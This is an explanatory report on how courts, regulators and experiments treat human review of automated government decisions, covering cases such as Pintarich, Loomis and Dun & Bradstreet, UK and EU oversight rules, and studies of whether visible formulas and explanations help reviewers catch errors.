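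In an Australian tax dispute, judges disagreed about whether an official had made a decision. Mr Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, according to HWL Ebsworth's *The ATO and when a Decision is not a Decision* (2018). He asked the office to cancel the interest and agree a payment plan. Sladen Legal's *Decisions, decisions, decisions* describes how an officer with the power to decide entered information into a computer template, and the system produced a letter. It said that the office would accept about A$839,000 by 30 January 2015, and that this figure included the interest. Mr Pintarich borrowed the money and paid. The office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

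The appeal came before three judges of the Federal Court of Australia, Kerr, Moshinsky and Derrington (2018), in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington accepted that an ordinary reader would take the letter to settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision has two elements, which AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) sets out:

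1. somebody reaches a conclusion through a mental process;
2. there is an outward sign of that conclusion.

The letter supplied only the second element, because the officer had not read it before it went out and had not concluded that the office should cancel the interest. There was therefore no decision to cancel it, and Mr Pintarich lost. The majority thought the facts so unusual that the ruling would cause little uncertainty elsewhere.

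Justice Kerr dissented, writing that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" because agencies increasingly produce complex decisions with little or no human thought. An officer with authority had deliberately used the system, and the result looked to everyone like a decision. Kerr considered it unfair to let an agency issue such a letter and later disown it because of what its officer had or had not been thinking. The person who receives a letter cannot know what the officer was thinking.

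The majority had reason for its view, because Parliament gave the power to cancel interest to the tax commissioner and his delegates, and a template that misstates their intention could otherwise give away public money. But the tax office chose the template and could have checked the letter with little effort, whereas Mr Pintarich arranged a large loan because he believed it. Under Kerr's approach, the party that could most easily have prevented the error bears its cost.

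The ruling has awkward consequences for officials who approve outputs they do not understand. Suppose that software recommends refusing a woman's claim for benefits. If the software sends the refusal without an official seeing it, the majority's test implies that nobody has refused her. She still has no benefit, and she may have no decision to challenge in court. If an official reads the word "refuse", accepts it and clicks a button, the official has reached a conclusion and shown it. There is then probably a decision, even if the official could not give a single reason for it.

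The test thus requires some thought but does not set how much is enough. Australian law addresses that through a separate duty to engage in an active intellectual process with the material. An official who clicks without considering the claim has probably made a decision that a court could set aside. The duty requires the official to consider the claim itself, and a conclusion that the software is usually right is not obviously a conclusion about this woman. The majority did not have to decide which conclusion is enough, because the tax officer had reached neither.

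### A score that the judges accepted

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of a secret risk score in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses a defendant's answers and criminal record to estimate the risk of another offence. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three scales, which the judge mentioned, among other things, when he sent Loomis to prison. Northpointe, which made the tool, would not disclose how COMPAS weighed the answers.

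Loomis argued that he could not show that a secret calculation was wrong. The court replied that he could check what went into it, because it used his own answers and public records. That is a weak argument, because he could correct a record of an arrest that never happened but had no way to find out whether the formula gave arrests too much weight. The teachers in Houston also knew some of the data behind their scores, and Judge Smith did not think that was enough.

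The court's better argument was that the score had not decided the outcome. A year later, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas described the tool as only a "non-determinative factor" in the sentence. The sentencing judge had other reasons, including the seriousness of the conduct, and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. In Houston, by contrast, Smith did not believe that a hearing officer could freely disregard the number the district used to identify bad teachers.

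Under the Wisconsin court's conditions, judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Each sentencing report that contains a score must include warnings that the weighting is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether such tools overstate the risk of minority offenders. These warnings give a judge general reasons for caution but do not help her work out whether a particular score is too high, and she may find it hard to ignore a "high risk" label when she writes her independent reasons. Nobody can check whether she ignored it, since the only evidence is her own word.

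Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but was troubled by how little the court knew about COMPAS. The judges had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief. It therefore set rules for a tool it did not understand, which may explain why the rules address how judges use the score rather than whether it is accurate.

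### Newer software in government offices

The Federal Court of Canada took a similar approach to immigration software in *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023). A visa officer had refused an Iranian man a work permit with the help of Chinook, a program that displays and processes applications in bulk. The applicant argued that the refusal could not be called reasonable until the government explained the software. Justice Brown held that an officer had made the decision, and that the court had to judge from the record and the reasons whether the result was reasonable, whether or not software had helped produce it. This kind of review can catch a mistake that shows in the reasons, but it does little for an applicant whose officer has signed plausible standard wording.

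Judges can assess a written report better when they have independent evidence to compare it with. In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, ruled on immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists. She mentioned in a footnote that a body camera had recorded an agent asking ChatGPT to write a report from one brief sentence and several images. She wrote that this practice undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports did not match the video. Without the video, she might have had no reason to doubt a fluent report. She did not rule on whether agents may use such a tool.

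### Which faults courts can find

Courts find a fault most easily when it appears in the documents. The judges in Arkansas needed only the notice and the letter to see that the state had not described its new method. In Idaho, Judge Winmill could tell from the department's correspondence that it gave no reasons. Judges can find both faults without statistics, but finding them does not show whether the figures were right, and an agency can correct either fault and keep the formula.

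Bad data and missing tests are discovered when an agency has to open its records and somebody can pay to have them read. The Idaho case took Eppink's team more than 2,000 hours, and there were experts' fees as well. He said his clients were lucky to have found a legal aid lawyer with time to spare. A smaller programme could have much the same fault, but the amounts at stake would never justify the cost of finding it.

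Courts can also notice a bad formula by its results if they have something to compare them with. Idaho had staff who reconsidered budgets, and Arkansas had the hours that nurses had set for the same people. These comparisons gave the judges a reason to look further, but they were not conclusive. The nurses may have been too generous, as Arkansas suggested when it said that the old system invited favouritism. Such evidence disappears as a tool gets older, because first-time applicants have no earlier budget, and an agency that stops letting staff reconsider the results no longer learns how often they would disagree.

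If a formula is slightly too harsh on everyone with the same illness, the error is much harder to detect because no single result looks absurd. Errors in a claimant's favour also tend to stay hidden. Some of the Arkansas recipients whose hours rose may have received more than they needed, but they had no reason to sue. An official who could explain the tool might notice either kind of error. If no official can, somebody has to test the tool on many cases whose right answers are known.

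A lawsuit can delay that testing. Idaho's programme manager said the department had always intended to test its budget tool regularly. The department stopped on legal advice after the claimants sued.

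## What legal rules require a reviewer to understand

In Idaho and Houston, people found out only by suing that nobody in the agency could explain the software it used. Lawmakers, regulators and courts in Britain, France and the European Union have set rules on what somebody must understand about software that influences a decision. The Australian duty to "read, identify, understand and evaluate" a prisoner's representations concerns the file instead. The British, French and EU rules differ on who must understand what, and when, and they use "understand" for several quite different abilities.

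### Four ways to understand one score

Suppose that a benefits agency uses software to score claims for the risk of fraud, and stops payment when a score exceeds 70. Every claim starts at 20 points. The software adds 6 for each change of address in the past two years, 25 for a new bank account and 17 for a second employer. A woman who has moved twice, opened a bank account and taken a second job scores:

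20 + (2 × 6) + 25 + 17 = 74

An official must confirm the suspension before it takes effect. She might understand the score in four ways, each of which would help her notice a different mistake.

| Threshold | What the official knows | A mistake she could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the tool's limits | In tests, 40 of every 100 claims above 70 were fraudulent, and nobody tested the tool on people in refuges | The woman moved twice because she was escaping a violent husband |
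| Following its general logic | The tool adds points for recent changes in a person's life | All her changes have one innocent cause, a divorce |
| Explaining one result | Without the new bank account she would have scored 49 | The account is an old one that the bank renumbered |
| Reproducing the result | How to work out the score from the agency's approved formula | The approved formula gives only 15 points for a new account, so she should have scored 64 |

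An official can have one of these abilities without the others. A clerk with a calculator can reproduce the score of 74 without knowing why a new bank account is worth 25 points. An official who knows that 60 in every 100 high scores are false alarms has good reason to be careful, but cannot tell from that whether this woman's score is one of the 60.

The difficulty of each also depends on the software. If a large machine-learning model had produced the score of 74, the official could still learn the model's test results, and anyone with the same version could rerun it and get the same number. But she could say little about its general logic except that it had found patterns in past claims. Changing one fact at a time would show how much the bank account affected the score, but not why.

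### The British test

Britain's new rules on automated decisions, part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu 2026, *Automated decision-making*). A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Whoever applies this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, but the test does not mention understanding.

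The *Data Protection Act 2018* sets a parallel test for law enforcement. A minister may specify by regulations, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. A police force may withhold the usual safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, if it reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. The suspect then depends almost entirely on how well one officer understands the result.

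Most of the detail comes from draft guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, issued on 31 March 2026. Its chapter on the test is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. For human involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
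- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand "the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks";
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unchecked. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as review.

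For the fraud score, the criterion on training covers the tool's limits and general logic. On a natural reading of "outputs", it also covers explaining a single result, but it does not require the official to reproduce the 74. An agency could offer a training certificate as proof that it meets the criterion, but the certificate would not show that the official understood this woman's score. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the reviewer was involved. That record would be better evidence if the official had to write down why she confirmed the suspension instead of only ticking a box.

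The ICO illustrates meaningful involvement with an easy case, in which a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness and a manager reviews the data before giving a warning. The manager can see what time the employee arrived. Another chapter of the draft, *What is ADM?* (2026), has a harder example. An insurer's software picks out words, phrases and sentiment in drivers' social media posts, sorts the drivers into "safe" and "unsafe", and turns this into a risk score. A reviewer could learn those steps quickly and still not know whether a particular driver is dangerous. The ICO accepts that reviewers often find profiling difficult to explain or challenge fully, and advises organisations to assess their profiling critically. It does not say that some scores may be too obscure for anyone to review meaningfully.

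The draft is less helpful about long files. It treats using AI to summarise a meeting as usually outside the rules, because such a summary rarely affects anybody's rights. A summary of an asylum interview, however, feeds into a decision that does affect the applicant's rights. A caseworker who read only the summary might fail the requirement to take the relevant data into account, but the ICO does not discuss this case.

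### What follows from failing the British test

An agency that fails the test because nobody is meaningfully involved in the decision can usually still use the software lawfully. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO describing the 2025 reform as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The agency must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

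An agency that counts its official as meaningfully involved owes the woman none of these safeguards, so it has a reason to overstate what the official does. Some organisations seem to overstate it by mistake. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, the ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment software and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

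A regulator could look for reviewers who always agree with the software. The ICO suggested this years ago. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes its advice that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The share of cases in which a reviewer departs from the software's recommendation is the override rate. Suppose that an official confirms 500 scores in a row. If a tenth of them were wrong and a careful reviewer would catch half of the wrong ones, she should have overruled about 25. The chance that a careful reviewer would overrule none is:

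0.95⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000000007

But if only one score in 500 is wrong, a careful reviewer would overrule none of them about 61% of the time. An override rate of zero therefore proves little unless someone has measured the tool's error rate.

### The regulator's assessment of its own guidance

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI reported checking its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and a person can check an output without understanding it. The assessment also cites a count of at least 55 automated tools that British public authorities were using in November 2025. Ten of these tools made decisions that affected people's legal rights or entitlements, or had a similarly significant effect.

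The ICO considered more precise guidance that would have described the stages of automation and specified which ones involve people meaningfully. That option also included a wide review of technical measures. It matched the chosen option on four of the ICO's five criteria, but the ICO rejected it as too hard to deliver, partly because of the burden on small organisations. This leaves each agency to judge for itself whether its reviewers understand enough.

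To estimate costs, the ICO assumed that a manager would read its 14,184 words at 75 words a minute, which takes 3 hours and 10 minutes. At Brysbaert's average speed, it would take an hour. The slower rate seems reasonable for a legal text that the reader has to apply. At 75 words a minute, a 3,000-page file would take 200 hours to read instead of 63.

The requirement to understand a system's logic is a regulator's proposed reading of the statute, and a court could read it differently. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026), and the final version had apparently not appeared by mid-November. The regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September. Its report on online advertising, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions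 as forthcoming on 13 November. A statutory code of practice was also forthcoming, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the previous guidance stays available until the new version is final.

### Human oversight in the EU

The EU still has the kind of rule that Britain replaced. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) quotes 2017 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, under which human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives the score "draws strongly" on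 it. An agency therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an official make the final decision.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, approaches oversight through the design of the software. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, a category that includes many tools for public benefits, asylum, policing and the courts. The provider must supply such a system in a form that enables the people who oversee it to:

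- properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

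Article 14 clearly covers the limits of the fraud-scoring tool. To interpret a score of 74 correctly, the official would have to know that it means a 40% chance of fraud, not 74%. She might know this without being able to explain why this woman scored 74, and the article doesn't require her to reproduce the score. The provider must make understanding possible, "as appropriate and proportionate". Inspectors could therefore check the instructions, the training and the system's automatic logs, but none of these would show what an official understood when she reviewed a particular case.

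Tools that only summarise files may fall outside Article 14. The Act exempts some systems that do preparatory work for a human assessment, if they pose no significant risk and do not profile people. People are likely to disagree about whether a tool poses a significant risk if it can leave a fact out of its summary of an asylum interview.

Article 14 does not yet apply. Most duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

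### Why a formula is not an explanation

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman, CK, who wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The phone company refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. She asked the firm how it had reached that result. It said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

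A court in Vienna had to decide what the firm must hand over. It appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least the personal data the firm had used, its mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With this information, somebody could recalculate CK's score and check whether the firm had treated her like everyone else.

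The CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the system worked and of the result it gave them. The firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly. Sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail does not satisfy this duty, because most people could not understand either. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it may be appropriate to tell the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, the benefits agency could tell the woman that she would have scored 49 without the new bank account.

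The sum behind her 74 is so short that it hardly needs explaining. With 400 factors, it would be useless to nearly everyone. But a simple explanation can also be false, and CK could not have discovered this from the explanation alone. The CJEU dealt with part of this problem in its ruling on trade secrets. A firm that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An expert can then reproduce the score, while the person receives an explanation she can use. This division of labour seems sensible, but it depends on the authority or court being able to find and pay the expert.

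*Dun & Bradstreet* requires that the person affected be able to understand the decision well enough to contest it. The duty applies to solely automated decisions, so there may be no reviewer. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a related right to ask about the system's role and the main elements of the decision when an official bases it on a high-risk system's output. An official who confirmed the 74 without understanding it would have trouble answering.

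### Systems that rewrite their own rules

Software that keeps learning while an agency uses it creates a further difficulty, because an official who has learned its logic may be wrong about it months later. The CJEU considered such systems in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian rights group's case about airline passengers. Under an EU directive, special units compare passengers' booking data with police databases and with pre-determined criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. If the software flags a passenger, an officer must review the match before the unit passes it on.

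The court held that because the criteria must be "pre-determined", the units may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review". *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the case, also quotes the court's concern that it might be "impossible to understand the reason why a given program arrived at a positive match", which could deprive passengers of an effective remedy in court.

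Lawyers disagree about how much this rules out. One commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a website about constitutional law, calls the passage ambiguous and reads it as allowing machine learning only under very strict conditions. Another, also on Verfassungsblog (2023), calls the scope of the ban debatable but says the court clearly insists on meaningful human intervention. It is unclear how the ban applies to models that engineers train once and then freeze. A frozen model does not change its own criteria, so it seems to fall outside the ban as worded. But freezing it does not make the numbers inside it easier to read, so the court's concern about opacity applies just as much.

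The judgment also requires the units to give reviewing officers objective criteria for checking whether a match really points to somebody who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and to document the reviews. According to Commission figures that the court cited, officers found that at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The officers evidently did more than approve the software's matches, but some of the errors were probably easy to find, such as when a passenger shared a name with a wanted man.

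France's Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, had reached a similar position in decision 2018-765 DC. It allowed Parliament to let public bodies base some individual decisions on an algorithm alone, on several conditions. The decision must mention the algorithm, and the person concerned can ask for its main characteristics. If a legally protected secret prevents the body from disclosing how the algorithm works, the body cannot base a decision on it alone. The body also may not rely on the algorithm alone when it decides an administrative appeal.

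The Council also required the public body that runs the processing to have mastery (*maîtrise*) of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that the body can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to her. It concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation cannot be the sole basis of a decision. The duty resembles the institutional knowledge account in that it falls on the public body and not on the individual official.

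Among these rules, the French decision has the toughest consequence. If the benefits agency could not explain the score of 74 in detail, it could not suspend the woman's payment on that score alone, whatever the test results. But the agency could avoid having to explain the score by having an official sign each suspension, even if the official understood less than the engineers did.

### The rules side by side

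| Rule | Who must understand | What | When | Possible proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK draft guidance | The reviewer | Logic, outputs, limitations and risks | In every case, before the decision takes effect | Training records and notes of her reasons |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | Capacities and limitations, and how to interpret the output | While the system is in use | Instructions, training records and logs |
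| *Dun & Bradstreet* | The person affected | How the system used her data to reach the result | When she asks for an explanation | The explanation, checked by an authority or court |
| *Ligue des droits humains* | The officer who reviews a match | Whether the match points to a real suspect | After the match, before the unit passes it on | Written criteria and records of the review |
| French decision 2018-765 DC | The public body | How it applied the algorithm to this person, in detail | During use, and after every change | Whether it can produce the explanation |

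None of these rules requires the reviewer to reproduce a result. That seems right for the 74, because recalculating every score would waste an official's time, and a second program could do it better. But somebody else should then recalculate a sample, or nobody will notice when the software departs from the approved formula.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules on human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government software. He also reviewed research on how people work with such tools and concluded that they mostly cannot tell when the software is wrong, although the policies assume that officials can.

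He argues that the policies then do harm by making faulty tools acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about a tool by saying that an official makes the final decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned somewhat similarly in *Loomis*, when it allowed judges to use a secret risk score as long as they did not let it determine the sentence. The official's role also makes it easier for others to avoid blame. If the woman with a score of 74 turns out to be honest, the agency and the software company can both say that an official confirmed the suspension, even though the official could not have seen the fault.

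The British rules are open to this objection. If Green is right, a course on the system's logic will do little to help reviewers find errors. Yet an agency that provides the course can argue more strongly that its decisions are not automated and so do not require the safeguards for automated decisions.

Green would keep officials involved in these decisions, but he would first require the agency to show that it should use the software at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the case before the agency could adopt the tool.

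*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists purposes that people in these roles serve besides correcting errors, such as giving reasons, treating the person with dignity, and slowing a process down. A woman who has lost her income may want to explain her divorce to somebody even if this rarely changes the outcome. People value these things, but they do not support an agency's claim to the public that its officials will catch mistakes. The paper also warns that adding a person to a system can make it worse, and calls for lawmakers to say what they expect that person to do.

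Others think that oversight fails because agencies arrange it badly. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that an overseer needs enough power over the system, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and the right intentions. An official who has one minute for each case and cannot see the claimant's file lacks at least suitable access to the facts, which training would not supply. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), proposes treating overseers as democracies treat people in power, by requiring them to justify what they do and having other people check them. Article 14 takes a small step in this direction by generally requiring two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on certain kinds of remote biometric identification. But if neither can see why the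 system produced the match, they may both make the same mistake.

In the passenger reviews, officers rejected most of the matches, which counts against a sweeping version of Green's claim. They could compare each match with information the software had not used. An official who has only the 74 cannot do that, so it matters whether she can telephone the claimant or look at the bank records. Leaving nobody with the power to change a result can also harm people, as it did home-care recipients in Arkansas.

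Green's demand for evidence is compatible with most of these replies, and the benefits agency could meet it with a trial. It could take 200 old claims that scored above 70 and have since been resolved by investigators. If the earlier tests were accurate, about 120 of the claimants would be honest. Officials would decide the claims without knowing what the investigators had found. If they cleared 100 of the honest claimants and few of the fraudulent ones, the agency could fairly call their review a safeguard. If they cleared only ten of the honest claimants, it would need a different reason for using the tool. Under Green's proposal, the agency would have to publish the result and win approval before it stopped anybody's payments.

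## Experiments on whether simpler models and explanations help reviewers

Rules that require a reviewer to understand a system's logic are based on the assumption that people use software better when they can see how it works. Researchers test this by giving one group the software's output with an explanation and another group the output alone, then comparing the two groups' answers. These experiments measure several different things, which are easy to confuse.

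An official who reviews the fraud score of 74 may feel that she understands it. She may be able to predict what score the software will give the next claimant. Or she may be able to detect the software's errors, for instance by noticing that this claimant moved house twice to escape a violent husband. An agency that presents its reviewers as a safeguard is claiming that they detect errors. Their confidence and their ability to predict scores support that claim only if they help reviewers detect errors.

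### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

The best-known experiments on this subject are in a paper that first appeared in 2018 and in its final form in 2021. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. In four experiments, the participants estimated what apartments in New York had sold for, with the help of a model. The simplest version of the model was:

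price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. One group saw this formula and its prediction. A second group saw only the same prediction. Two more groups had a model that also used six other facts, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway, and again only one of these groups saw the formula. The last group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave almost identical predictions.

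Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were odd. The researchers had invented one of them, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the formula gives:

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

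The model would price the same apartment at $816,000 if it had one bathroom. It therefore adds $700,000 for two more bathrooms, which the occupants of a one-bedroom apartment hardly need. The cause of the mistake is visible to anyone who can see the formula.

Participants who saw the two-feature formula were much better than the others at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box. On the apartment with three bathrooms, participants who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who did not. A second experiment gave the same results with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to match the rest of the country.

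The results were less clear for the other odd apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for about $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. People who saw a formula and people who didn't moved about equally far from the model's prediction, although those who saw one ended up further from the real price. All four groups with a model did worse on this apartment than the group without one, even though the model had helped people with ordinary apartments. A tool that makes reviewers more accurate on average can therefore still make them less accurate on an unusual case.

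The harm from seeing the formula was modest. A standard calculation turns the test result for the three-bathroom apartment in the first experiment into standard deviations, a measure of how much participants' answers usually vary:

2.97 × √(1/495 + 1/503) ≈ 0.19

If participants who saw a formula were paired at random with participants who did not, the one who saw it would correct the price by more in about 45 out of 100 pairs, assuming the answers follow a bell curve. If the formula had no effect, the figure would be 50. The table gives the equivalent figure for each of the three outcomes.

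| Outcome | Who is compared | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling confident that the model was right | Two-feature formula against eight-feature black box | 56 | 52 (could easily be chance) |
| Predicting the model | Two-feature formula against the other three groups with a model | 73 | 76 |
| Correcting the three-bathroom price | Either formula against either black box | 45 | 40 |

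Seeing the formula made people better at predicting the model but worse at correcting its largest mistake. The sizes of these two effects are only roughly comparable, because the prediction figures average ten answers per person and the correction figures use one. People's confidence was a poor indicator of either effect, since it rose slightly in one experiment and hardly at all in the other.

### The information-overload reading

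Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of numbers distracts people from the apartment's oddities. They also suspected anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their next estimate towards it. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their final estimate. People who saw the formula had often guessed the prediction correctly, but it was far too high. People with a black box had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, and this lower guess helped them make a better final estimate.

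In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all twelve prices before hearing of any model, then revised their estimates. The harm disappeared, and people who saw a formula corrected the odd apartments just as well as everyone else did. The researchers also measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $700,000, sees a prediction of $1,500,000 and finishes at $1,100,000 has moved halfway and scores 0.5. These scores did not differ reliably between the two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box. It also made no difference whether participants were told that the black box's price came from a model or from a human expert.

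The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, removed that anchor by dropping the step in which they guessed the model's prediction. All of them used the two-feature model, and half saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, participants again stayed closer to the model's wrong price if they saw its formula than if the model was a black box. With the warning, both groups moved further from that price, and there was no reliable difference between them.

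This supports the overload reading but does not prove it. Nobody recorded where participants looked. Two multiplications and a subtraction are also not much information, so "distraction" may be a better word than "overload". The warning asked people to take the layout into account, and some may simply have followed that instruction. Before the experiments, the researchers had also considered that an explanation might persuade people by making the price seem more reasonable. That idea fits less well with the results for ordinary apartments, where people who saw the simple formula did not follow it more closely. Overload is still commonly cited, and Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) list it with overly complex or misleading explanations among the reasons explanations fail.

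Agencies could try two remedies without knowing which interpretation is right. A benefits official could write down her own view of a claim before she opens the fraud score, which takes time but makes her look at the claim first. The software could also flag unusual cases, but a flag only works for oddities that somebody foresaw. The researchers could warn people about the bathrooms because they had designed the apartment around the model's weakness.

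They had found that weakness by reading the formula. A visible formula may therefore be more useful to people who test a model and have time to look for cases where it fails than to a reviewer who sees it beside every case. That is a good reason to publish the formula even if reviewers work better without it on their screens.

### How long an explanation should be

If too much information is a problem, a shorter explanation might help. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, using rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A rule might give one kind of food for a calm alien and another for an alien that is grumpy when it rains. The researchers recruited 900 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and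 did not get distracted.

Each question asked participants to predict what the system would recommend, check whether a recommendation followed from the rules, or work out whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. The researchers varied the length of the rule set from two to ten lines. In separate experiments, they varied how many new concepts the rules introduced and how often the same terms came up.

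Each extra line added about one second to the time people took, and each new concept added about six. Across the range tested, new concepts slowed people by around 20 seconds and greater length by around 10. Repeating terms made little difference. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept was written out within a longer rule than when it had its own name and definition. An official who shortens a technical note by inventing abbreviations may therefore make it slower to read.

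None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, meaning one too large to put down to chance. This offers limited reassurance, because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already follow such rules, but an agency cannot exclude officials who get confused.

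The type of question affected accuracy far more. In the experiments on length, the odds of a right answer were about four to five times lower when people had to work out the effect of a changed fact than when they had to predict a recommendation. Someone who predicted correctly 90% of the time would get about 62% to 69% of the changed-fact questions right. This supports the EU court's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet* that a company tell people how a change in their data would have altered the result. It is better for the software to calculate this than for a claimant or an official to work it out from the rules.

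Participants also rated explanations with longer rules or new concepts as harder to use. These explanations took more time but did not make people measurably less accurate. Lage and colleagues point out that slow questions also meant lower pay per hour, which may have affected the ratings. The ratings did match accuracy on the changed-fact questions, which participants found harder and got wrong more often. But an official who says that a shorter explanation is clearer may only mean that it is quicker to read.

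Participants in this experiment were not asked whether a recommendation was good for the alien, and the rules were correct by definition. Their task was like that of a clerk who checks that a score of 74 follows from the approved points table. The clerk's answer would be correct even if the table were unfair.

### Officials who follow advice they already agree with

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied decisions closer to government work in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Decision Making* (2023). Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, alongside other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. This test is narrow because it can't detect people who trust algorithms and experts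 equally but trust both too much.

A second experiment repeated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They did not find it in a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants. They suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made civil servants more wary. The scandal may be the reason, but one experiment cannot separate its effect from that of training or experience.

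*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predicting crime. They too trusted and followed recommendations when these matched their professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust.

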